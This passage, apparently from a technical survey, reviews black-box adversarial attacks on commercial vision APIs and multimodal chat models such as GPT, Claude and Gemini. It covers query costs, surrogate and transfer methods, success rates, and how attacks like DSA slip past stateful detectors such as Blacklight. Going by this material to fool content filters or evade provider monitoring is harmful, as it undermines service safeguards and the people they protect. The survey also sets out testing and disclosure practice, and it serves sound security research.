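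The last column gives minimum times, because some attacks have to wait for answers. NES can send the 50 pictures for one gradient estimate together, since none depends on the others. Each change in Square Attack depends on the previous answer, so its queries have to be sent one after another. If each answer takes half a second, 2,317 queries in sequence take about 19 minutes, although the rate limit would allow them in just over one minute.

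Sending several images in one request may help less than it seems. Product Search accepts up to 16 images per request, but Google charges for each image. Google Cloud's Vision API has separate quotas for requests and for the use of each feature, so a customer can reach either limit. Customers can ask for a higher quota, but they must justify it, and Google may refuse.

### Set-up queries and local computing time

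Some attacks send many queries before they start on the first picture. If set-up takes $Q_0$ queries and serves $N$ pictures, the full cost per picture is

$$\bar{q}_B + \frac{Q_0}{N}$$

The class correspondence matrix of Inkawhich and colleagues takes 50,000 queries, which adds 500 queries per picture over 100 pictures but only five over 10,000. Attacks that first build a copy of the target need many more queries to set up. Suya and colleagues mention DisGUIDE, which copies a model through its answers and needs at least four million queries for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Those queries would cost about 6,000 dollars at Google's label price before the first attack, and a service with thousands of labels would probably require more.

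A report should state $Q_0$ separately, because readers will have different numbers of pictures in mind. $Q_0$ should include queries used to find example photographs or tune settings, but not the tester's controls, such as clean pictures sent twice or random noise, because an attacker would not send them.

Attacks also take computing time on the attacker's own machine, and counting it can reverse a ranking based on queries. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with BayesOpt, a label-only attack that uses a statistical model of past answers to choose each new query. BayesOpt succeeded more often at low query counts, but RayS did far better when they compared the attacks by running time. BayesOpt's model has to keep a matrix with a row and a column for every query, so 1,000 queries mean a million entries and 10,000 mean 100 million. An attacker who fears detection would choose BayesOpt, while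 one with unlimited access to a model on their own hardware would choose RayS.

Transfer attacks send only one query, so local computation accounts for almost all the resources they use. Researchers usually give each attack the same number of gradient steps, which favours methods with slow steps. At 100 steps, MIDI-FGSM looked slightly worse than its relative SMI-FGSM. But it is nearly twice as fast, and it did better when Suya and colleagues gave every attack 30 minutes for a batch of five pictures. Six minutes per picture on one graphics card is not long for someone who has a single picture to get past a filter. For that reason, Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until success stops rising, and limiting them by time where a limit is needed.

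### What a provider can notice

A query attack produces a conspicuous pattern of requests. NES sends thousands of copies of one picture, with differences too small for a person to see, and few customers have any reason to do that. A defence that judges each picture separately can't use this pattern, but a stateful detector can, because it records earlier requests and compares new ones with them.

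Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2020) proposed such a detector in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. A network turns every incoming picture into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for similar pictures. The system then measures the average distance from the new picture to its $k$ nearest predecessors from the same account:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left\| e(x) - e(x_i) \right\|$$

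Here $e(x)$ is the list for the new picture and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the predecessors. If $d(x)$ falls below a threshold, the system flags the account. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) is a variant that stores compact fingerprints of pictures and looks for new pictures that share many fingerprints with an old one.

Both designs must avoid flagging honest customers who send similar pictures, such as a shop with 30 views of one shoe or a fixed camera that photographs an empty car park every minute. A looser threshold catches more attacks but flags more of these customers. On a service with a million requests a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 false alarms daily. Other researchers have disputed how well stateful detectors work against attackers who know about them.

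Monitoring gives low query counts a value beyond the money they save. It also makes some queries more expensive than others. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that attack research has counted the wrong thing, because it treats all queries alike. If a filter blocks violent pictures, a request that it lets through looks like ordinary use, while a request that it blocks may count against the account. With a price $c$ for every query and an extra cost $c_f$ for each flagged one, an attack costs

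$$c\,Q_{\text{all}} + c_f\,Q_{\text{flagged}}$$

Suppose one attack sends 1,000 queries, of which the filter flags 500, and another sends 3,000, of which it flags 100. At 0.0015 dollars per query and an illustrative 1 dollar per flag, the first costs 501.50 dollars and the second 104.50. A count of queries alone would make the first look three times as efficient. Many label-only attacks resemble the first, because they search along the boundary between two answers and keep landing on both sides of it.

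A report on a filter test should list blocked and unblocked requests separately, and note whether the provider sent a warning, slowed the account down or closed it. A provider may record an attack without reacting, so an account that stays open does not prove that the attack went unnoticed. Transfer attacks are much harder to catch by comparing requests, because the attacker can send just one picture.

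### Permission and disclosure

Paying for requests does not give a tester permission to attack the service. Terms of service often forbid customers from bypassing safeguards, probing for weaknesses or copying the model, and may allow the provider to close the accounts of those who do. Before sending any requests, a tester should read the current terms, keep a dated copy, and ask the provider in writing if the terms don't make clear whether the test is allowed.

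A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that follows stated rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies for a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Some companies make similar promises in their bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. These promises cover only the products and kinds of flaw that the programme lists, which may not include wrong labels on photographs.

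In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it does not apply in other countries.

Even with permission, the tester should use an account under their real name, stay within the quotas and send only pictures they have the right to upload. If the test succeeds, the tester should tell the provider before publishing the result. A useful disclosure contains the clean and perturbed files, the full outputs with dates, the settings of each request and the number of queries, so that the provider can repeat the result even if the service has changed. Security researchers often give vendors 90 days before publishing a software flaw. Retraining a model may take longer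 and may not remove the weakness, so the tester and provider should agree on which details to withhold as well as on a publication date.

Permission can also change what the test measures. A provider that knows about the test may exempt the account from monitoring or raise its quota. The success rate then describes the model without the full set of limits and detectors that an ordinary attacker would face. Researchers should report which protections were active during the test.

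## What tests on commercial vision services have found

Researchers have reported attack success rates from 6% to 100% on commercial vision services. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked models that they had trained through the services (*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked Clarifai's ready-made tagging service (*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*). The latest test in the table is by Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability of White-box Perturbations*. The table gives perturbation bounds in steps out of 255.

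| Test | Service | What the attacker knew or saw | Success rule | Bound | Queries per picture | Pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | MetaMind | all ten labels | any wrong digit | 77 | 1, after about 9,600 for set-up | 10,000 | 84% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2016 | Clarifai | no label list | irrelevant labels, or labels close to the wanted one | none | 1 | 100 | 76% misled, 18% close to the wanted label |
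| Hosseini and colleagues, 2017 | Google | returned labels | all labels different | none | up to 7 | 100 | 100% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Google | returned labels and scores | wanted label first | 25 | not reported | 1 | success |
| Mao and colleagues, 2022 | Google, Baidu, Amazon, Alibaba | nothing during the attack | no label for the object left | 25 | 1 | 200 per setting | 6% to 23% on average |
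| Cai and colleagues, 2022 | Google | returned labels and scores | top label changed | 12 | 2.9 on average | 100 | 91% |
| Shen and colleagues, 2024 | Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent | one category per answer | category changed | 16 | up to 1,000 | 20 | 70% to 90% |

The rates do not form a trend, because the rules, bounds and query budgets differ from row to row. CG-Attack fooled Imagga on 17 of 20 pictures, but that result is not part of a trend either, for the same reason.

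### Services trained on the researchers' own data

MetaMind let customers upload labelled pictures, automatically trained a classifier on them and labelled new pictures on request. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits. After 36 hours they could query a classifier that was 94.97% accurate, but they could not see its architecture or weights. They then attacked it as if someone else had supplied the training data, using only the labels it returned.

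Their attack trains a surrogate on the service's answers:

1. Collect a few pictures of each class and ask the service to label them.
2. Train a surrogate on these pictures and labels.
3. Make a new picture from each old one with the formula below.
4. Ask the service to label the new pictures, add them to the collection and train the surrogate again.

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x F_y(x)\right)$$

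Here $F_y(x)$ is the surrogate's score for the label $y$ that the service gave to $x$, and the step size $\lambda$ was 0.1. The formula moves each picture in a direction that changes the surrogate's output quickly, so the service's label for the new picture helps correct the surrogate. Papernot and colleagues also tried sending pictures of random noise, but surrogates trained on the resulting labels learned nothing useful.

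Each round doubles the collection, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. To save queries, the attacker can stop doubling after a few rounds and add a fixed number of pictures per round instead. With three doublings and then 400 new pictures in each of three rounds, the total would be 800 + 1,200 = 2,000.

"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" tested surrogates built from two starting collections, one of 150 pictures from MNIST's test set and one of 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop's trackpad. The surrogates correctly identified 81% and 67% of other MNIST digits, respectively, which is poor for this task. Yet when the researchers perturbed 10,000 digits with FGSM, MetaMind misread 84.24% of those computed on the first surrogate and 78.72% of those computed on the second. Using trackpad drawings instead of MNIST pictures therefore lowered the attack's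 success rate by less than six percentage points.

The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, or 77 steps out of 255, far more than later tests allow. Random noise is unlikely to explain the result, since Szegedy and colleagues found that a classifier still classified half of the digits correctly under much stronger noise. The same method, with simpler surrogates, also fooled a model hosted by Amazon on 96.19% of the perturbed pictures and one hosted by Google on 88.94%.

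The errors were concentrated in a few classes. With a perturbation bound of 0.25, MetaMind classified 89% of the perturbed 3s as 8s, so an attacker who wanted that label would have succeeded with most of these images without using a targeted attack.

In a separate experiment on their own computers, Papernot and colleagues tried nine surrogate architectures against one target. They concluded that the choice of architecture had a limited impact, but the share of successful transfers ranged from 43% to 76%. The surrogate with exactly the target's architecture reached 76% and the next best reached 66%, so a wrong guess about the architecture lowered the success rate by at least 10 percentage points.

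These tests apply to custom-trained models with a short, known list of labels. Training a surrogate in this way is much harder on larger tasks. Shen and colleagues tested two later attacks of this type on CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 4,000 queries, and neither succeeded on more than 31% of the images.

### Clarifai and the use of several surrogates

Liu and colleagues computed perturbations using downloaded ImageNet networks and sent each finished image to Clarifai once, without training anything on Clarifai's outputs. They did not know Clarifai's training data or its label list, which differed from ImageNet's.

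They expected a picture that fools several networks to be more likely to fool another one. For a targeted attack on $k$ surrogates, they minimized

$$-\log \left( \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, p_i(\hat{y} \mid x') \right)$$

where $p_i(\hat{y} \mid x')$ is surrogate $i$'s probability for the wanted label and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Suppose four equally weighted surrogates give "snake" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, and the attack tries to raise it. It can do so without fooling every surrogate, and in the experiments some surrogates did keep resisting.

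Liu and colleagues chose wanted labels that were far in meaning from the original ones. They tested 100 pictures computed on a single VGG-16 network and 100 computed on four networks. As a laboratory comparison, they also sent both sets to a ResNet-152 that had not served as a surrogate:

| Surrogates | Average change | ResNet-152: exact wanted label | Clarifai: irrelevant labels | Clarifai: labels close to the wanted one |
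|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 24 steps | 2% | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks | 31 steps | 38% | 76% | 18% |

The 18% success rate on Clarifai is lower than the 38% on the ImageNet network, even though a label similar to the target counted as a success on Clarifai. For example, when the image showed a viaduct and the target was "window screen", Clarifai returned "window" and "wall". The lower rate suggests that targeted attacks succeed much less often on an unfamiliar service but still sometimes work.

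However, the perturbations were large. The average change in the table is the root mean square over all pixel values, and the researchers set no limit on it. Under a bound of 16 steps, this average cannot exceed 16. The pictures made with four networks also had larger changes than those made with VGG-16, so the ensemble may not account for all of the improvement.

Liu and colleagues judged Clarifai's answers by eye. In their published examples, they ranked its labels first by rarity in the test and then by score, which can move a distinctive wrong label to the top. They did not report how random noise of the same size affected Clarifai. Noise could account for some of the 76%, but is less likely to explain labels that resemble the wanted one. In the laboratory, noise never produced the wanted label on any of their five networks.

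### A few queries to Google Cloud Vision

An attacker who can use a service's scores need not weight all surrogates equally. Cai and colleagues search for the best weights instead of searching over pixel values. They give each of 20 ImageNet networks a weight $w_i$ and compute the perturbation that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i\, L_i(x+\delta)$$

where $L_i$ is the attacker's loss on surrogate $i$. The first query uses equal weights. If it fails, the attacker picks one surrogate and computes two new perturbations, one with more weight on that surrogate and one with less. The attacker sends both to the target, keeps the better one and moves on to another surrogate.

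The attack by Cai and colleagues adjusts only 20 surrogate weights, whereas TREMBA adjusts 1,568 numbers. In targeted laboratory tests on three ImageNet networks, with a perturbation bound of 16, their attack needed an average of 1.8 to 3.0 queries and succeeded on at least 95.9% of pictures. TREMBA needed 70 to 100 queries and succeeded on 85% to 91%. Against one of these networks, the attack with equal weights succeeded on 54% of pictures at the first query, and adjusting the weights raised this to 96% within 50 queries. The target's answers therefore helped substantially even when the surrogates and target shared training data.

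Cai and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on Google Cloud Vision with a perturbation bound of 12. It changed the top label of 91 out of 100 pictures, using an average of 2.9 queries. They compare this with the 8 queries that the TREMBA paper reported for a similar experiment with a limit of 500 queries.

The average of 2.9 queries per picture probably leaves out the nine failures. Cai and colleagues allowed at most 50 queries per picture, and if each failure had used all 50, the failures alone would have added 4.5 queries to the average over 100 pictures. Counting them at the limit gives an average of about 7.1 queries per picture, which is still very few.

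TREMBA's 8 queries do not show which search method is better on Google's service, because the two experiments were run separately and the surrogates, the pictures and Google's model may all have differed. It is also unclear how many of the 91 successes came from the first query. If most did, the 20 surrogates contributed more to the result than the search for weights.

With 20 surrogates, each perturbation took about 18 seconds on one graphics card, so 2.9 queries also required nearly a minute of local computing.

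If a service returns no scores, the attacker can run the search on a public network, save the perturbations and send them to the service one after another. Cai and colleagues tried this on six ImageNet networks. Targeted attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time on five of them but only 63% of the time on a vision transformer, whose architecture differed from those of most surrogates. They did not test this version of the attack on a commercial service.

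### 180 transfer attacks on four services

Mao and colleagues tested which laboratory findings about transfer attacks hold on real services. They attacked object classifiers from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu, and gender classifiers from all but Google. For each task, they combined surrogates, training methods and attacks into 180 settings and applied each setting to the same 200 pictures, producing 36,000 perturbed pictures.

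For the object task, they trained surrogate models on about 500 pictures from each of ten ImageNet classes. Most were ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers, either trained from scratch or adapted from a network pretrained on all of ImageNet. They used the training pictures unchanged, augmented them with rotations and other transformations, or added adversarial examples. They ran nine attacks on each surrogate, most with a perturbation bound of 0.1.

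They published regression results rather than a rate for every combination of service and attack. The regression gives each service's average and estimates how many points each attack adds or subtracts. Adding these numbers together gives the approximate rates below, in percent, for pictures whose original object no longer appears in the service's answer. The last row is a later experiment by Mao and colleagues with random changes, described earlier:

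| Attack | How it works | Google | Baidu | Amazon | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LLC | one step towards the surrogate's least likely class | 31 | 27 | 15 | 14 |
| FGSM | one step away from the correct class | 30 | 26 | 14 | 14 |
| PGD | ten FGSM steps | 23 | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | searches for a small change | 18 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepFool | searches for a small change | 18 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
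| Random signs | no gradient, but a surrogate screens the patterns | 39 | 37 | 17 | 25 |

The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that an attack adds the same number of points on every service, but the regression accounts for 90% of the variation between settings.

The average rates over all ResNet settings were 23% for Google, 19% for Baidu, 7% for Amazon and 6% for Alibaba. An attacker who picked a setting at random, with the poor ones included, would expect these rates. Mao and colleagues did not test ensembles like those of Liu and colleagues, so a skilled attacker could probably do better with one query.

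On the gender task, Baidu classified 11.7% of perturbed male faces as female and 6.9% of perturbed female faces as male. The corresponding rates were 4.9% and 8.2% for Alibaba, and 3.6% and 2.8% for Amazon. Baidu had a higher error rate on male faces and Alibaba on female faces, a difference that a single average for each service would not show.

### Which laboratory findings held

| Laboratory finding | Result on the services |
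|---|---|
| Single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones | held on both tasks |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | the surrogate's wrong label appeared in 3% to 10% of answers |
| A larger change per pixel value makes transfer easier | overall size mattered much more |
| Simpler surrogates work better | no steady trend with depth |
| VGG surrogates work best | no family of architectures dominated |
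| A larger gap between the surrogate's raw scores makes transfer easier | did not hold reliably |

Single-step attacks may get better results because they change the picture more overall. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full bound, whereas PGD can move some values back in later steps, so its overall (Euclidean) change can be smaller even when the largest change to any value is the same. In a 512 × 512 colour picture, moving all 786,432 values by 0.1 gives an overall size of 88.7, while moving only half of them by 0.1 gives 62.7.

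Mao and colleagues found a correlation of more than 0.8 between an attack's overall size and its misclassification rate, compared with at most 0.41 for the largest change. They then calculated how much the largest change contributes once overall size is taken into account. If $r_2$ and $r_\infty$ are the correlations of the overall size and the largest change with misclassification, and $r$ is the correlation between the two sizes, the remaining contribution is

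$$r_\infty - r\, r_2$$

With $r$ = 0.51 and illustrative values of 0.9 for $r_2$ and 0.4 for $r_\infty$, this is −0.06. The published values for the four services are close to zero, between −0.04 and −0.07.

This result shows that two attacks with the same bound may differ greatly in overall size, so a fair comparison has to report overall size as well as the bound. It does not show that the bound is unimportant. Because many of the attacks shared a bound of 0.1 and reached it, their largest changes varied too little to correlate strongly with anything.

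The random sign patterns had the same largest pixel change as FGSM and about the same overall size, but they fooled every service more often. The comparison may favour random signs, because a surrogate model screened the patterns, and pictures for which no pattern succeeded may have been left out. Even so, it gives little reason to think that FGSM's gradient helped fool these services, other than by making the change large.

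The evidence that targeted attacks transfer is also weak. Mao and colleagues tested only whether services returned the surrogate's wrong label more than 0% of the time. A service that sometimes returns such a label for an unperturbed picture would also pass this test. Mao and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues with the older finding that targeted attacks almost never transfer, but Liu and colleagues found this only for attacks using a single surrogate. Their ensemble attack had already reached a targeted transfer rate of 18% on Clarifai.

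### What an unknown architecture costs the attacker

Mao and colleagues found that the choice of surrogate mattered little within the range they tried, which is their most useful result for someone who cannot see the target's architecture. On the object task, the service alone accounts for 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates. Adding pretraining and training pictures raises this to 65.6%, and adding the attack raises it to 89.9%, while the depth of the ResNet adds almost nothing.

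One study of commercial vision services separately compared three surrogate architectures, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. None was best across the attacks. An earlier laboratory study had found that perturbations from VGG networks transferred widely, while those from other families seldom transferred outside their own. That pattern did not appear on the commercial services.

Mao and colleagues conclude that a surrogate of suitable depth can outperform both shallower and deeper ones. On the four services, a 16-layer VGG surrogate raised misclassification by 7.8 points compared with an 11-layer one, while the 13-layer and 19-layer versions made no measurable difference. On a laboratory target, a 34-layer ResNet also outperformed the 18-layer and 50-layer versions.

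But the three ResNets performed almost identically on the services' object classifiers, and on gender classifiers the 50-layer ResNet was about two points worse than the 18-layer one. VGG-16's advantage could come from that particular trained network rather than from its depth. Training several networks of each depth would show which. Until then, an attacker has little reason to prefer one depth, and a tester should use several surrogates.

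More accurate surrogates did not always produce better attacks. Pretraining on ImageNet improved the surrogates' accuracy by about five points. On the object task, it lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points but made the services return the surrogate's wrong label 2.0 points more often. On the gender task, it raised both rates. Mao and colleagues infer that accuracy is a poor measure of how similar a surrogate is to a service.

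The tests also covered how confident the surrogate was in its wrong answer. Some attacks require a minimum gap between the raw scores of the top two classes. Raw scores have no fixed scale, and doubling all of them doubles the gap without changing the answer. In the tests, a larger gap between the two classes' probabilities reliably helped, but a larger gap in raw scores did not. An attacker with several candidate pictures should therefore probably send the one with the largest gap in probability.

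Attacks also transferred more often when they started from pictures that the surrogate already misclassified, and Mao and colleagues recommend using such pictures. Some of them may be difficult for the service too, and would have counted as successes without any perturbation.

### Labels only, with up to 1,000 queries

The 2024 test by Shen and colleagues shows what an attacker can do with more than one request but no scores. Their Dispersed Sampling Attack (DSA) keeps generating new transfer attacks until one works:

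1. Add random noise to the original picture.
2. Choose a limit for the size of the perturbation.
3. Choose one of four ImageNet surrogates at random and compute an attack on it.
4. Send the result to the service. If the label is wrong and the perturbation is smaller than the best so far, keep it and choose that surrogate more often.

The random noise changes the surrogate's gradient, so each round produces a different perturbation. An existing query attack then starts from the best perturbation and searches for a smaller one.

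The services return broad and narrow categories, and Shen and colleagues counted only changes in the broad one. This is harder than replacing one breed of dog with another. They compared DSA with five other hybrid attacks on 20 pictures. The results for a bound of 16 steps were:

| Service | DSA, success rate | DSA, mean queries | Best of the other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 70% | 335 | 50% |
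| Microsoft Azure | 90% | 133 | 70% |
| Baidu | 85% | 168 | 65% |
| Tencent | 90% | 108 | 70% |

The means count each failure as 1,000 queries. On Amazon, the 14 successes averaged about 49 queries, so the six failures account for most of the mean of 335.

DSA beats its best rival by four pictures on every service. If the two attacks were equally good, a four-to-nothing split would still occur by chance 12.5% of the time. The lead is more convincing on Amazon when the test limits the overall size of the change instead. In that test, DSA succeeded on 18 pictures and its best rival on nine. However many pictures both attacks succeeded on, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 3% of the time.

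The attack of Brunner and colleagues, one of the rivals, failed on every picture and every service. This failure is little evidence that the services are robust, because the attack was very unlikely to succeed within its budget of 1,000 queries. In the laboratory, it had needed at least 1,500 queries on average for ImageNet pictures when the test limited the overall size of the change, and it had never succeeded when the test limited the change to each pixel value.

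Shen and colleagues did not run RayS or the other label-only attacks that need the fewest queries when the change to each pixel value is limited. They also did not report how often DSA's first picture worked. The test therefore shows that label-only access was enough to change most of these 20 answers, but not that DSA is the best way to change them.

The 2022 and 2024 tests both included Baidu and Amazon, and Amazon was harder to fool in nearly every comparison. Amazon may have a more robust model or simply a different set of labels, since a broad label such as "sports" can remain after an attack removes "baseball".

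DSA may also be harder to detect than an attack that sends many small variations of one perturbation. In a laboratory test on CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues ran it against Blacklight, which compares each picture with earlier ones. DSA still succeeded on every picture, while three of the five other attacks succeeded on at most about 10%. Shen and colleagues do not say whether any of the commercial services used such a detector.

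### Why old success rates expire

A company can replace the model behind a service without changing the service's name or address. According to Mao and colleagues, Amazon said that its image service continued to learn from new data. Cummaudo and colleagues observed labels and scores changing within 11 months. Some of the services that researchers attacked no longer exist. Ilyas and colleagues note that by 2018 Google had turned the Prediction API, which Papernot and colleagues attacked, into a different product.

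Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) published HAPI, an archive of about 1.7 million answers that commercial services, including image taggers, gave between 2020 and 2022. A tester can compare answers from different dates to see whether a model changed, for the services and pictures the archive covers. Finding out whether the changed model was easier or harder to attack requires a new test.

To find out whether a service is still vulnerable after its model changes, a tester has to run the whole attack again, not just resend an old perturbed picture. A query attack often stops just after the service's answer changes, so the picture lies close to the old model's decision boundary. A slight change to the model may then restore the correct label, even though a new attack would succeed as easily as before.

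Hidden image processing causes a similar problem. A service normally has to resize customers' pictures, which come in many sizes, before its network can classify them. Suppose it halves the width and height by averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. If an attack has changed the four values in a block by +16, +16, −16 and −16, the changes cancel, but if it has changed all four by +16, the average changes by the full 16. If the signs are random, the root-mean-square change falls from 16 to 8.

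Two attacks that look equally strong in the submitted files can therefore differ greatly once they reach the network. JPEG compression also alters fine detail. A transfer attack does not account for this processing unless the attacker guesses what it is and includes it when computing the attack. A query attack adapts to it automatically, because the service's answers already reflect it.

In a laboratory test, Shen and colleagues found that processing images before classification can make attacks less successful. They placed ComDefend, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier. When attacks were limited in how much they could change each pixel value, DSA's success rate fell from 100% to 73%, and that of a rival attack, HybridAttack, from 99% to 59%. ComDefend was designed to remove adversarial perturbations, so ordinary resizing or compression may have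 a smaller effect.

A test report therefore has to state:

- the date of every request, or at least the first and last dates for each attack;
- the exact endpoint and region, and the model version if the company names one;
- the settings of the request, such as the maximum number of labels and the minimum score;
- the dimensions, file format and compression quality of the pictures as sent;
- the largest and overall changes, measured after saving and reopening the files;
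- the raw answers to the original, perturbed and control pictures, before any labels are merged or removed.

The raw answers matter most for later comparisons. With the complete lists of answers for the 100 pictures that Cai and colleagues tested on Google's service, for example, anyone could count how many of the 91 successes also meet a stricter rule. Querying the service today can't reliably recover this information, because the model that gave the answers may no longer exist.

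## Multimodal chat models: targets that answer in free text

A multimodal chat model accepts a picture with a written request and answers in sentences. GPT, Claude and Gemini are commercial examples. If a customer uploads a photograph of a bicycle and asks for a description, the model may write "A red bicycle leans against a brick wall" or another sentence with the same meaning. There is no label set to discover, so an attacker doesn't need a proxy class or a list of possible answers. But success is harder to check, because the tester needs a way to judge whether a sentence means what the attacker wanted, whereas a program can easily check whether "dog" ranks first in a list.

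### Moving a picture towards the features of another

Most attacks on these models use a second picture to specify the answer the attacker wants, as CD-MTA does for classifiers. For example, to make a chat model describe the bicycle as a dog on a beach, the attacker supplies a photograph of a dog on a beach. The literature calls this second picture the target image, but this report calls it the "example picture" to avoid confusion with the target model.

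Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, explain why this can work without access to the target. In most current systems, an image encoder first turns the picture into features, and a language model writes the answer from those. Companies keep their own encoders secret, but anyone can download others, such as those of CLIP. The attacker hopes that a picture which resembles the example in the eyes of several public encoders will also resemble it in the eyes of the hidden one:

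$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \left[ 1 - \cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_t)\big) \right]$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x_t$ is the example, $f_m$ is the features from encoder $m$, and $w_m$ is that encoder's weight. For example, if there are two encoders with weights of 1 and the perturbation raises the cosines from 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.7, the sum falls from 1.3 to 0.5. After a few hundred gradient steps, the attacker sends the finished picture to the chat model once, so this is a transfer attack.

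Current work builds on two attacks from 2025. One is M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues published under a title that claims over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. According to *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), M-Attack uses three CLIP encoders and aligns randomly cropped regions with the example picture. Because the crop changes at every step, the perturbation has to carry the example's meaning in many parts of the attacked picture.

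Feature optimal alignment, or FOA, is an earlier attack by Jia and colleagues. It addresses a weakness of the formula above, which compares one summary of each whole picture and ignores the detail. The encoders also output features for each small patch. FOA groups these into $K$ clusters per picture and looks for the cheapest way to match the two sets of clusters, which is an optimal transport problem:

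$$\min_{P \geq 0} \; \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(1 - S_{ij}) \qquad \text{with every row and column of } P \text{ adding up to } 1/K$$

$S_{ij}$ is the similarity between cluster $i$ of the attacked picture and cluster $j$ of the example, and $P_{ij}$ is how much of cluster $i$ the attack matches to cluster $j$. Suppose each picture has two clusters, and the example's are "dog" and "sand". The attacked picture's first cluster has similarities of 0.8 to "dog" and 0.3 to "sand", and its second has 0.4 and 0.6. Matching the first to "dog" and the second to "sand" gives a total mismatch of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, while the opposite matching gives 0.65. FOA picks the matching with the smaller total, then changes the attacked picture to make the matched clusters more alike. Wang and colleagues measured 245 seconds per picture for FOA and 105 for M-Attack.

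### Four sets of tests from 2026

Wang and colleagues published PRAF-Attack in May 2026. It starts from a coarse version of the example picture, adds detail in stages and aligns the encoders' middle layers. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presented FRA-Attack in the same month. FRA-Attack aligns the fine detail in the patch features and smooths the gradient, to remove quirks of the surrogates. (These are not the Yuan and colleagues who built GuidedRay.)

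Two more papers followed in October. IAU-FOA, the new attack by Jia and colleagues, gives less weight to poorly matched clusters and computes each step on copies of the image with altered brightness and colour. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) introduce VISTA in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*. This attack covers parts of the image and uses a chat model's written answers to determine where to put the perturbation.

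All four used a bound of 16/255, 300 steps and pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, with originals from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and examples from MSCOCO, a public photograph collection. They also scored the results in much the same way. The target model describes both the attacked picture and the example picture, and a second language model, the judge, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The details differ:

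| Attack | Surrogate encoders | Pairs of pictures | Score that counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAF-Attack | 5 | 1,000 | more than 0.5 |
| FRA-Attack | 3 | 1,000 | more than 0.5 |
| IAU-FOA | 5 | 1,000 | at least 0.5 |
| VISTA | 8 | 100 | at least 0.3 |

The prompts were similar. Wang and colleagues asked for one sentence of at most 20 words, Jia and colleagues for at most 25 words, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy for a description of any length.

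The most recent models in these tests are the five that Jia and colleagues attacked in August 2026. M-Attack-v2, a successor of M-Attack that averages over several crops, and MPCAttack, which combines encoders of different types, served as baselines:

| Target model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
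| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The margin over the stronger baseline ranges from 7.3 points on Claude Opus 5 to 30.7 on GPT-5.6 Luna. Even the smallest margin is unlikely to be due to chance. Both attacks ran on the same 1,000 pairs, and in the worst case for this comparison, exactly one of them succeeded on 561 pairs, the stronger attack on 317 and the baseline on 244. Two equally good attacks would produce a split that uneven less than 0.3% of the time.

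PRAF-Attack reached 92.5% on GPT-4o, 60.8% on GPT-5.4, 81.3% on Gemini 2.5 and 70.2% on Gemini 3.1. The newer version of Claude was easier to attack, with 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, and the stronger baselines also did better on 4.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that an update does not guarantee better robustness. They do not say which size of Claude they used, so a difference in size may have contributed. The results of Jia and colleagues show no steady trend either. IAU-FOA fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on 3.7 Flash.

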